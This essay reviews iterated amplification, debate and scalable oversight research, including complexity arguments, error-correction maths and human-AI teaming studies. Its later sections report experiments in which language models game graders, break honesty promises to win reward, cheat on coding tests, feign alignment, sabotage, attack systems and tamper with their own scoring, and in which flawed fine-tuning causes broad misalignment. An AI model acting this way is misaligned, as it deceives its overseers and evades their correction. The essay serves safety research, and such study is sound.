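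If messages use a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are a million possible two-word messages, and a team could try every one in advance to see whether any leads to a bad response. There are 10³⁰ possible ten-word messages, which is too many to try. Christiano mentions people who each receive less than 100 bits of information, and 100 bits also allow about 10³⁰ messages (2¹⁰⁰). Messages therefore have to be much shorter than what most people would call a briefing if a team is to check every possible one.

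Restricting people to tiny messages may lose much of their understanding. An experienced planner can look at a map and sense that a junction will jam. She learned this from thousands of maps and may be unable to put it into words. If she sees only "junction, four roads", she can't use that skill. Christiano credits Wei Dai with an impossibility argument along these lines. People may be able to use what they learned from experience only when their brains receive the same kind of input, in which case no arrangement of tiny messages can draw on it.

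Christiano accepts that the system would lose such skills, but he thinks it can learn them again. If the planner's skill came from facts about traffic, the system can study traffic data. Its people need to give it a good general way of learning from data, one that works even when each of them sees only a small piece. This answer seems fair for traffic jams but weaker for the planner's sense that a design is unfair to people without cars. No amount of traffic data would restore that sense, which is part of the standard that *X* is supposed to learn from her.

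Christiano's proposal for keeping people safe from bad inputs, security amplification, limits how much each copy sees. It assumes that inputs which make a normally well-behaved person fail badly are rare and complicated, so short, simple ones are mostly safe. The system then handles a complicated input by having many people look at small pieces of it. A majority vote among several copies would catch a copy that slips up at random, but some inputs fool every copy in the same way, and the vote would then be wrong.

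Suppose someone asks why the Roman Empire was so successful, and the evidence is the entire internet. The person at the top sees only the question and knows that the internet exists. They ask narrower questions about roads, taxes and armies, and the people who receive those ask narrower ones still, until someone at the bottom looks up a single fact. The people at each level then do a little combining and pass the result back up. This way, nobody reads a long, persuasive page written to mislead them, so an attacker would have to build a deception out of pieces that all look harmless.

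With this protection, the tree needs many more steps to process the same material. Some process must also split the input, and it has to be simple enough that the input can't corrupt it. Splitting a text into ten-word strings would probably be safe, but it would destroy any meaning that runs across the cuts. The amplified system is also supposed to oversee *X* by inspecting it. For safety, it would have to do this through the same narrow messages, which would make it much harder to understand what *X* is doing.

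The most serious drawback of short messages is that they make people more like transistors. Each person is harder to manipulate but less able to tell what the whole system is doing, which was Yudkowsky's complaint. Security amplification addresses the worry about a gullible human but somewhat worsens the worry about a system that nobody understands, and Wei Dai's dilemma between the two remains unresolved.

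### Weapons design may split better than moral judgment

Even if many tasks can be split, some will probably split better than others, and Wei Dai worried that this could produce a dangerous mix of abilities. For example, "Design a more destructive nuclear weapon" splits fairly naturally into questions about physics, materials and engineering, but "Find a way for rival countries to live in peace" may split much less well. AI systems could make the imbalance worse, because they tend to do best where there is plenty of data and a clear result, and moral philosophy has little of either.

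A system like this could be dangerous even while trying to help. It might give a government excellent advice on building a weapon but shallow advice on whether to build it. It could also be less corrigible, because to ask for approval at the right moments, it has to recognise which of its actions people would object to. If that ability lags behind its engineering ability, it may do something drastic without realising that it should have asked.

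Christiano's general answer to incompetence is to keep a well-meaning system away from jobs where its mistakes would be catastrophic. That doesn't help much here, because deciding which jobs those are takes the sort of judgment that the system is worst at improving.

This worry doesn't give much support to explicit rewards, however. A reinforcement learner also improves fastest where results are easy to measure, and the results of weapons tests are easier to measure than justice. Amplification at least offers a way to improve moral reasoning without measurable results, provided that people can split that reasoning into parts. How far they can is an empirical question, and it matters more than average performance across all tasks, because a system that handled most work well and moral questions badly could leave people worse off than one that was mediocre at everything.

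### Yudkowsky and Irving in August 2026

Eight years after his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky debated Geoffrey Irving for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. Irving had helped invent AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems argue about a question and a human judges who is right. He had worked at several AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute, and was by then chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation. Much of the discussion was about scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people can't judge unaided. Debate and amplification are both forms of it.

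In *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky and Irving began by taking turns stating beliefs that the other might reject, and used the height of a hand to show how much they disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, meaning the alignment of systems far more intelligent than people, to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

The emphasis was different in 2018, when Yudkowsky wanted to settle the technical questions first and warned that talk of governments and huge budgets could make the dispute look political. Christiano agreed that the dispute was almost entirely technical. A claim about institutions holds a method to a higher standard, because the method could be sound in theory and still fail if its users are careless or rushed. That matters for amplification because its users need to choose good people, split tasks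 without introducing harmful searches, and accept delays for the sake of security.

Irving is more hopeful, but he takes the problem of obfuscated arguments very seriously. These are long arguments whose many steps each look fine, but which contain a mistake that even an honest and capable debater can't find. They resemble Yudkowsky's bureaucracy, where every clerk's work seems to be in order but the result is wrong. Irving thinks that experiments on scalable oversight since researchers first described the problem have been too underpowered to detect it. He wants more debate experiments with human participants, and datasets that deliberately probe for such arguments. If he is right, a small experiment in which splitting works well should do little to reassure sceptics, because the failure they predict may appear only in arguments too long for anyone to check.

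## Evidence on whether the amplified system stays ahead

For *X* to keep improving, it must gain more from amplification in each round than it loses in distillation. Whether this happens depends on how the gain and the loss change as *X* gets stronger.

### Where improvement stops

Let a be *X*'s ability at some kind of task, G(a) the amount that help adds, and L(a) the amount that *X* loses in copying the result. After one round, *X*'s ability is

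a + G(a) − L(a)

*X*'s ability rises as long as the gain G(a) is larger than the loss L(a), and stops rising where the two are equal. The gain will probably shrink as *X* gets stronger, so such a point likely exists.

Suppose that ability runs from 0 to 100, that help adds 10 − a/10 points to an *X* with ability a, and that copying loses 4 points. An *X* at 30 gains 7 points, loses 4 and moves up to 33. Improvement stops at 60, where the amplified system scores 64 but copying loses the whole 4-point lead. If copying lost only 2 points, *X* would reach 80. An experiment in which an assisted person beats the unassisted learner is therefore not enough evidence for the method, which also needs evidence that the lead is larger than the loss from copying.

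Other limits would remain even if *X* copied perfectly. Christiano calls them obstructions in his 2016 essay on *capability amplification*. An obstruction divides all possible policies into a lower and a higher group, and nobody can amplify a policy in the lower group into one as good as any in the higher group. His example is a person whose brain holds an arbitrary yes or no for every string of bits. Others can learn an answer only by reading the person the string, one bit per second. If the amplification procedure lasts N seconds, no arrangement of helpers can find the answer for a string longer than N bits.

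A planner's values could present the same difficulty. She might need to live with a tram line for a year to find out what she thinks of it, while the procedure gives her a day. Christiano accepts that this obstruction may be real but doesn't think it is important, because a system that understood only the basics of human preferences could stay under human control and learn the rest later.

### How far perfect splitting could go

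Under some simple assumptions, repeating an amplification procedure indefinitely should converge on a single best policy, which the essay describes as very similar to HCH. So if a crowd of people who each work for one day can't organise themselves to do a task, amplification won't be able to do it either. Christiano's example of a hard task is writing a very good textbook on general relativity using only people who have never encountered calculus, which is much like Yudkowsky's later challenge about Hessian-free optimisation.

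Complexity theory gives a more exact upper limit for problems with definite answers. The class PSPACE contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. A typical one is deciding whether a formula with alternating layers of "there is" and "for every" is true, like the question whether some timetable gets everyone home whatever disruption occurs. HCH can solve this by splitting the formula into cases. The person asks one copy whether the formula holds when the first variable is 0 and another whether it holds when that variable is 1, and each copy does the same with the next variable. With 64 variables, the tree ends in 2⁶⁴ cases, about 18 billion billion, each trivial to check.

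A debate between two AI systems can settle the same formula by following a single path through the tree. One debater sets the "there is" variables, the other sets the "for every" variables, and the judge checks the one case they reach after 64 moves. If both play perfectly, the debater with the true answer wins. A judge limited to polynomial time can settle any PSPACE question this way, which is far more than most computer scientists believe such a judge could settle alone.

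These results assume a person who never makes mistakes and, in the case of debate, players who always make the best move. They also don't cover distillation, since a tree of 2⁶⁴ cases may have no shortcut that a network could learn.

### Errors that double at every level

Suppose *H* splits a question in two and needs both replies to be right, and *X* gets each of them right 99 percent of the time. If the mistakes are independent, *H* answers 0.99², or 98.0 percent, of such questions correctly. Assume that *X* copies these answers perfectly and that *H* then relies on them for questions one level harder. Each level squares the accuracy, so after d levels it is

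0.99^(2^d)

which comes to 85.1 percent after four levels and 27.6 percent after seven.

The simplest remedy is to ask three copies and take the majority. If each copy is right with probability p, at least two of them are right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

and this lifts 99 percent to 99.97 percent. The table shows what happens if *H* takes such a vote at every level. In the last column, half of *X*'s original mistakes are ones that every copy makes.

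| Levels of splitting | No vote | Vote, all mistakes independent | Vote, half of mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 99.88% | 99.0% |
| 2 | 96.1% | over 99.99% | 98.0% |
| 3 | 92.3% | over 99.99% | 96.1% |
| 4 | 85.1% | over 99.99% | 92.3% |

If mistakes are independent, voting removes errors faster than splitting adds them, as long as *X* starts above about 89 percent. If half of the mistakes are shared, voting allows only one extra level before the decline continues as before. The benefit of voting therefore depends mostly on whether the copies make different mistakes, and copies of one network tend to make the same ones.

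Christiano's scheme reduces errors through a step called reliability amplification. Three copies of the agent discuss a question, each proposes an answer, and all three vote for every proposal they approve of. The scheme picks one of the proposals with the most votes. If each copy has a small probability ε of being bad, the chance that two are bad is about 3ε². When only one is bad, the outcome depends on whether the good copies can recognise each other's answers as good.

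Voting is easy for sums, which have one right answer, but a city may have dozens of acceptable transit designs. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and every copy picks among them at random. If the good copies can't recognise one another's answers, no vote will bring the error rate below 1 percent. The scheme also needs copies of roughly equal ability, since a bad copy much cleverer than the others could talk them into a harmful answer.

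Voting has a price, because copies that spend their time arguing have less of it for the question itself. Suppose each round of splitting adds s points of ability and multiplies the error rate by m, while each round of voting costs v points and divides the error rate by n. Ability can then grow with no loss of reliability only if

s / log m > v / log n

For example, suppose splitting adds 10 points and doubles the error rate, while voting subtracts 6 points and cuts the error rate to a quarter. Two rounds of splitting and one of voting then leave the error rate unchanged and gain 14 points. If voting subtracted 25 points instead, the same three rounds would lose 5. Christiano thought the condition quite plausible but by no means certain.

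Redundancy can work very well when the steps are small and definite. The online note *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks* cites MAKER, a system that voted across independent samples from a language model and made no errors in a million steps. According to the note, MAKER could rely on deterministic checks. Weaker checks can also work if they pass right answers more often than wrong ones, but they must be repeated many times. The note argues that when language models do the checking, the main limit is that their mistakes are correlated.

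Distillation tightens this limit, because once *X* learns to give the majority answer, its copies will agree more often and the next vote can correct less. Voting can therefore improve *X* once or twice by removing random errors, but it can't sustain improvement over a series of rounds. Sustained improvement requires splitting questions into parts, which lets *H* answer questions that no copy could answer before.

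### Judging an argument one step at a time

Christiano's 2016 essay recommended studying amplification with people before trying it on machines. Ought, a research non-profit, ran such studies, including an experiment that tested whether people could judge an argument if each of them saw only one step of it. William Saunders and colleagues published the result in 2020. According to a summary in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), the judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their judgments of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

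That fits Wentworth's doubt about splitting hard problems among people who each see only a small part. But judges' errors alone could have produced it. If a judge wrongly rejects a sound step 5 percent of the time, a sound argument of twenty steps has only a 36 percent chance of being accepted, even if the argument splits well.

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a worse difficulty in 2020, after work on debate. Barnes, then at OpenAI, told Filan in 2021 that debate is closely related to iterated amplification. Both methods break a question into subquestions. According to Christiano and colleagues, the main difference is that in amplification an independent copy of *X* answers each subquestion, while in debate a debater committed to one side answers it.

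The difficulty that worries Irving is the obfuscated argument. Suppose a debater argues in a thousand steps that a tram tunnel won't flood, and each step looks 99.9 percent certain. One step is wrong, but neither debater knows which. The honest debater has good reason to distrust the conclusion, perhaps from similar tunnels, but to win she has to point to the faulty step, and she has only a one in a thousand chance of guessing it.

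If each of a thousand steps is 99.9 percent likely to be correct, the chance that all of them are correct is only 37 percent (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), so the judge could refuse to accept the argument. But a sound argument of a thousand steps would look the same to the judge, who must either reject every conclusion that takes a long argument to establish or risk accepting false ones. Amplification's use of independent copies doesn't solve this problem. If *X* can't find the faulty step, the copies of *X* that check the steps can't find it either, and every reply that *H* receives will support the wrong conclusion.

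Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered a partial answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, only assigns a probability to each. The prover must then pick one probability and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. A prover that has hidden a flaw without knowing where it is can't tell which estimate is wrong, so the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and his colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent.

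The proof requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't overturn the conclusion. The tunnel argument isn't stable, because lowering the probability of every step from 100 to 99.9 percent takes the conclusion from certain to unlikely. The method therefore protects the judge by requiring a more stable argument. The theorem can't establish whether true answers to hard questions usually have one.

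Zhang and colleagues ask when many small checks work better for a person than one big one. In their model, a language model defends a claim, a person with limited time checks details of the claim, and both can make mistakes. More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but each check also gives the person another chance to wrongly reject a true one.

Suppose a bad transit plan violates one in ten of its thousand requirements, and a planner checks requirements at random. The bad plan has less than a 5 percent chance of passing 29 checks. If the planner also wrongly flags 1 percent of the requirements that are met, a sound plan passes all 29 checks only 75 percent of the time. Random checks work when faults are common, but even a few hundred will probably miss the fault if the bad plan has only one, as an obfuscated argument does.

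For some tasks, a person can check the whole answer with one quick test. To check the product of two large matrices, they can multiply both the proposed product and the original pair by a random column of zeros and ones and see whether the results match. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so it passes five such tests at most once in 32. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which five of these tests meet their error targets, but spending the same effort on the full multiplication doesn't. However, they assumed the figures for how tiring each check is, and their simulations used a second language model in place of the person. In those simulations, the answers that the checking model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

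### Gains at run time and gains that last

OpenAI tried splitting up a realistic task in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). They trained GPT-3 on human demonstrations and comparisons to summarise short sections of a novel, then to summarise those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People could judge each summary quickly without having read the book, because they compared it only with the shorter text it was made from. The final summaries were sensible, but they matched human-written ones in quality for only about 5 percent of books. One plausible reason is that the lower levels may drop a detail that looks minor in chapter three but matters in chapter thirty.

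The model went through the whole tree for every new book and never learned to produce the final summary in one run. The experiment therefore tested amplification without the distillation step that iterated amplification depends on.

The same is true of recursive language models, which Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab introduced in 2025. A program stores a very long text outside the model. The model writes code to search the text, cuts out the parts it needs and calls itself on them. This lets it handle inputs about a hundred times longer than it could read at once. The method resembles the 2018 plan for long documents, except that the model splits the text itself, and does so well enough to be useful.

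This is good evidence that splitting up a task can improve on what a capable model does alone, at least when the task is hard because there is a lot of material. It is weaker evidence for tasks like weighing costs against fairness, where everything relevant might fit on two pages. The model also keeps splitting tasks at run time, so the result doesn't test whether the gain would survive training a model to imitate the whole system.

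Splitting can also help with supervision even when it doesn't improve the answers. Aaron Sandoval and Cody Rushing report in *Factor(T,U)* (2025) that it strengthens monitoring of an AI system that its users don't trust. For iterated amplification this matters mostly for safety, since people can keep a fault they notice out of the next round's training data.

A direct test of the full loop would train a language model on answers assembled from its own subanswers, without being given correct answers, and then test it again without splitting the questions. The 2018 puzzles remain the clearest case in which a learner kept its gains over several rounds, but they were split by a hand-written rule. In 2019, Evans and colleagues proposed applying the method to high-school mathematics to see whether learning to split problems does better than ordinary supervised learning. Later work has often trained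 models on problems whose answers can be checked instead.

A developer who is willing to spend the compute to run a slow tree for each question needs G(a) to be positive and can ignore L(a), but the resulting system can't do more than one tree can with the current *X*. Iterated amplification is meant to improve on this by starting each new tree from a better *X*, but there is little evidence for that part.

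### What a person adds once the learner is stronger

In the 2018 plan, a person coordinates the copies of *X* throughout training. Language models are now better than most people at many of the tasks that people are supposed to help them with. An early warning came from CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes critiques of other models' work. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), CriticGPT outperformed individual people, and although people did better with its help, the teams did no better than CriticGPT alone.

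Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for a task where a human-AI team would perform best. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model, and asked whether each was accurate. An AI rater split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 75.1 percent for individual people and 80.6 percent for a majority vote among them.

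The researchers also measured the AI rater's confidence fairly reliably by running it 50 times on each sentence and counting how often it gave the same verdict. On the 280 sentences where its verdicts were least consistent, it was right 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for people. Using people's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

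Jain and colleagues then tried nine kinds of assistance on the harder sentences. Showing people the AI's verdict and reasoning made them more accurate when the verdict was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Accuracy improved overall only when people saw the search results and quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict. With that assistance, the combined system reached 91.3 percent.

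A person and an AI together can beat a stronger AI alone, here by 3.6 percentage points. But people supplied the answer for only about 15 percent of the sentences, and they acted as independent checkers rather than coordinators, since the AI did all the splitting. After more practice, people working alone got 82.7 percent right, up from 75.1. Evidence from the AI then no longer made a measurable difference, and showing them its full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

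*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on a much wider set of tasks and got less encouraging results. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions that involved tasks such as spotting deception, unsafe plans and factual errors. Committees of three people were right 62.5 percent of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet 65.3 percent. On 12.7 percent of the questions, the committee was right and Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0 percent.

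One of their methods, iterative subtask delegation, resembles iterated amplification with the roles reversed. Gemini divides the question into subtasks, fills in the answers it is confident of and leaves the others to a person. It then splits the unresolved parts further or assembles a final answer for the person to review. Committees that worked this way scored 64.5 percent, 2 points higher than without help but only about 1 point higher than Gemini alone. The comparison with Gemini may be a little unfair to the method, because Gemini could search the web on two of the eight datasets when it worked alone but not when it assisted.

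The average does not show that help made the committees' answers more like Gemini's, including when Gemini was wrong. On questions that Gemini got wrong by itself, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.2 percent without help to 21.8 percent with it. On questions that Gemini got right, their accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points.

Like independent copies in a vote, people are valuable in such a team because they tend to make different mistakes from the other members. Shi and colleagues found that people's errors correlated less with the models' errors (0.41) than Sonnet's and Gemini's errors did with each other (0.60). Assistance removed much of that independence. In iterated amplification, the assisted person's answers become the next *X*'s training data, so a mistake the person adopts from *X* becomes a training label for the next *X*. This shrinks the gain most on the questions where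 *X* most needs correcting.

How people used the system helps explain this. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96 percent of the subtasks, and in 86.5 percent of sessions it left the person nothing to answer. People mostly reviewed the answers it had given. The researchers also tried combining the answers afterwards, using various signals of confidence to decide which source to trust. Across 260 combinations, even the best rule for each one scored 0.3 points lower on average than using only the better source.

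I would not read too much into the exact figures. The participants were paid online workers rather than experts, the comparisons between conditions were observational, and the researchers chose the tasks because they are difficult for current models. Still, the pattern matches what Jain and colleagues saw when they showed people a verdict. Showing evidence without the conclusion did less damage, so one remedy may be for *H* to ask the copies for facts about riders and costs and form a view before seeing any recommendation.

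The case for keeping a person involved is strongest on questions of values. Jain and colleagues argue that people are, by definition, more accurate than any AI on some questions about human preferences. A model may forecast passenger numbers better than any planner, but it can't be more right than the city's people about how much they care about riders without cars. It can only predict what they would say. This argument holds as long as people's answers are their own, and the experiments give some reason to worry that they may not be.

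Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025), in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, propose having an AI split tasks into pieces small enough for human judgment, because they think splitting by hand is hard to scale to complex tasks. In their design, a very capable planner divides a task into subtasks, and a second AI, about as capable as a person and regularly retrained on people's current values, solves and judges each one. The planner then combines the results, and training rewards it for both the judgments of the parts and the correctness of the whole.

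The proposal depends on a hypothesis it calls part-to-complete generalisation, which holds that a planner whose parts are all acceptable will also combine them acceptably. It gives an example where this fails, in which an AI has to book a restaurant that suits a group of friends. Asking each person's preference, finding a restaurant everyone likes and booking a table are all harmless steps. But if the planner books a table at every restaurant anyone mentioned and looks for the overlap afterwards, the group is left with many unwanted reservations. Yudkowsky similarly objects that putting good people inside a machine they don't understand doesn't guarantee that the machine as a whole will behave well.

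Mai and colleagues suggest limiting how the planner may combine the parts, keeping the subtasks near the limit of what people can judge so that less is left for the combining step, and asking the second AI to judge a summary of the whole. They had not yet tested any of this. As written, the training also adds up the rewards for the parts, so a planner might score better just by making more of them. The training also needs a rule-based program to check whether the finished answer is correct, which rules out tasks like designing a transit system.

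## Evidence on imitation and reward as carriers of a goal

When the amplified system outperforms the model being trained, it gives the model better answers to learn from, but training must also pass on the goal behind those answers. Supporters of imitation expect copying to do this more safely than maximising a reward. Experiments since 2018 have tested parts of that claim, mostly on models built for other purposes.

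### How copying errors build up

A program that learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver might pick the wrong action once in every thousand decisions, as long as the road looks like the recordings. Eventually a mistake takes it close to the edge of the road. The careful driver never drove there, so the recordings contain no example of steering back, and in the worst case every later action is wrong too.

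Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step on the driver's path, and T the number of steps in a run. A first mistake at step t can spoil that step and the T − t steps after it, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

ε(T + (T − 1) + ... + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

which grows as T²ε. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a bound of this form in 2010. A year later, with Geoffrey Gordon, they published a remedy called DAgger. The learner steers, the driver says what the right action would have been in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on these corrections as well as the recordings. If it can recover from any mistake within a few steps, the number of wrong steps grows only as Tε, where ε is now the error rate on the learner's own path.

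If ε is 0.1 percent, a run of 100 steps contains about 5 wrong steps in the worst case, and a run of 1,000 contains about 370. If the learner always recovers after one step, these figures fall to 0.1 and 1.

Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in 2024 that the gap is often smaller than this. If a run can lose at most R in total, and the learner departs from the driver at some point in a fraction δ of runs, its expected loss is at most δR. The older calculation allows δ to grow in proportion to T. But a learner that applies the same rule at every step gets T examples of that rule from each recorded run, so it learns more from longer runs, and δ need not grow at all. If the driver always acts the same way in the same situation, a learner trained only on recordings can therefore have a loss that grows in proportion to T instead of T².

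The proof assumes that the learner can represent the driver's rule exactly. *X* may be unable to do this in a single run, so corrections on the learner's own path still matter for iterated amplification.

When *X* writes a report on a transit system one word at a time, it could drift at any of thousands of steps. Iterated amplification has an advantage here over the careful driver, who would soon tire of commenting on another person's steering. The amplified system can take over any half-finished report by *X* and show how it would continue, though this takes more computation. *H'* already learns in much the same way.

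For language models, the equivalent of DAgger is on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer, and at each word the training compares the student's probabilities for the next word with the teacher's. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, write the quantity to minimise as

Σ D(pₜ ‖ qₜ)

where pₜ is the student's distribution at step t, qₜ is the teacher's, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the sum runs along the student's own answer. On-policy distillation reduces drift, but it uses the same measure that favoured the block-stacking robot which always failed.

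### Traits that travel with the answers

A network can also copy traits from its teacher that nobody can see in the training data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues had a language model with a preference for owls write lists of numbers. They trained a second model on the lists, and its preference for owls increased too, although the lists never mentioned them. This effect, which they called subliminal learning, occurred when teacher and student started from the same network and was mostly absent otherwise.

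Iterated amplification meets that condition almost perfectly, because the teacher is a person working with copies of the student. An odd preference in *X* could therefore persist through training on answers that look harmless to everyone who reads them. The person's contribution might dilute the preference, but subliminal learning is a good reason not to rely on reading the transcripts alone to check what *X* learns.

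It would be more worrying if such a trait grew with every round. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (an operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further). They gave language models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and a superstitious optimism, and then trained each generation on its predecessor's output. Another model scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score rose at least 15 points above its starting level in the fourth generation or later.

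When the models learned by supervised training, traits mostly faded or stayed the same, and one lasted twenty generations without getting stronger. Some traits did grow, but the growth was fragile. Superstitious optimism grew when the researchers started it off with 24 examples, but faded almost to nothing by the sixth generation when they used 26. When the models trained on free-form documents instead of chat replies, only 12 of 270 runs amplified the trait. Growth also tended to ruin the model. For example, one model that scored near the maximum for luckiness wrote mostly rows of lucky emojis.

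Traits did grow reliably under direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. The researchers always treated the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected. In some runs the trait reached its maximum possible level.

The preference runs in which traits grew carried the network's weights forward from one generation to the next, while the supervised runs restarted from the original model each time. When the preference runs restarted too, the growth mostly vanished, leaving little difference between the two methods. The results therefore don't show that imitation is safer than training on preferences. Iterated amplification matches neither original setting, because it imitates but never restarts *X*.

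A harmful trait is a problem even if it merely persists. Repeated copying won't reliably remove it, so *H* has to notice it and answer differently.

### What pretraining supplies

In 2018, *X* started with random answers. An *X* built today would start as a language model pretrained to predict an enormous amount of text, written mostly by people. Pretraining is itself imitation, and some researchers think it gives a model most of what it needs to know about human values. If they are right, *H* would only have to point to a standard that the network already contains.

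Some of the best evidence for this comes from experiments that made models behave worse. In 2025, a team including Owain Evans, who had proposed follow-up projects on iterated amplification in 2019, trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model became immoral in general, suggesting theft as a way to make money and giving dangerous advice to a bored user. In a related experiment, a model that learned nineteenth-century names for birds also began to express nineteenth-century opinions about women.

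Yudkowsky was among those who thought this might be very good news. If a few bad examples can move a model towards a general idea of badness, a few good ones might move it towards a general idea of goodness that it learned from human writing, and nobody would need to demonstrate every good act separately.

The insecure-code result should also worry supporters of imitation, because the model was trained by imitation. It copied examples of a narrow fault, with no score to maximise, yet its behaviour changed far outside programming. A careless habit in *H*'s demonstrations could have similarly wide effects.

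The way training presents an example partly determines what a model learns from it. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on flawed examples but added a request for the flaw to each prompt, such as an instruction to hard-code a solution that passes the tests. In four settings, the models learned less of the unwanted behaviour and lost little of the ability the training was meant to teach. Presumably they learned to produce the flaw when asked, and so were less likely to produce it elsewhere. The method requires someone to know what the flaw is so that the prompt can ask for it.

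Human writing also describes how AI systems behave. In preliminary work, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training on documents that discuss reward hacking by Claude, Anthropic's model, could make reward hacking more or less common, even though the documents contained no demonstrations of it. Pretraining may therefore give a model expectations about whether AI systems cheat, as well as ideas about what people value.

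A model that understands human values very well may still not act on them. In *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, Yudkowsky (2026) compares the part of a model that chats with users to the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who seems to have sincerely wanted good relations with the Soviet Union but didn't control Germany and learned of the invasion only hours beforehand. Yudkowsky thinks the part of a current model that promises to obey, and apologises when it hasn't, similarly doesn't control the part that writes code. This is more an interpretation than a measurement, since he based it on his own use of two models from the summer of 2026.

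### What reward training teaches

A learner that maximises a score could learn the goal its designers intended, or it could learn to produce whatever the grader approves. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader is right, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish a model that pursues its developers' wishes from one that pursues a high score. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents to give them opposite beliefs. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor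 and breaking it to finish a task. A model that pursues its developers' wishes should make the choice the leadership prefers in both cases, and one that pursues a high score should make the choice the grader rewards.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
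|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had become much more responsive to the grader, not simply more dishonest. It kept its promise more often than the early version when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. On a set of 14 coding tests, its tendency to side with the grader also rose over the run, while its preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. The run trained only for ability, without safety training, so the results aren't measurements of the o3 that OpenAI released. But they compare the same model with more and less reward training, and they are strong evidence that such training can teach a model to seek the grader's approval instead of the designers' aim.

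It is less clear how far this spreads beyond graded work. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model which learned to cheat on real coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (2026), the model engaged in sabotage, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to be aligned. They say that preventing the cheating, giving the model varied safety training, and telling it during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the damage.

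Yudelson and Ivanov tried to produce the same spread in two models with publicly available weights, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b. Both learned to cheat on coding tasks and sometimes cheated in new settings, but their scores on six tests of wider misbehaviour stayed near zero. They also cheated unevenly. In one maze task, a model could have exploited the file containing the scoring rule, but it seldom looked for it. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive for reward. They acknowledge that their training may have been too short, and unlike Anthropic, they didn't tell the models beforehand that the loopholes existed.

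They also found that the same two models did become broadly misaligned when trained by supervised learning on examples of bad behaviour, as in the insecure-code experiment. The training data differed, so this isn't a clean test of imitation against reward, but it is evidence against assuming that imitation is safer whatever the examples contain.

The findings of a larger Anthropic experiment fall between these results. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's own training tasks that they knew a model could cheat on. In simulations, the resulting model broke security rules, attacked systems that it had described as real, and interfered with its own scoring. The version from before this training never carried out unauthorised attacks. But where no grader was visible, the trained model appeared aligned,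 and the researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or gain reward beyond the current task.

Astral Codex Ten adds that the model would refuse to help with a terrorist plot in an ordinary conversation but could agree if the prompt presented the request as a graded task. This suggests that the good behaviour from earlier training survived but that reward training taught the model when to set it aside, which is little reassurance for a system that works mostly on graded tasks.

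Released models also cheat. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

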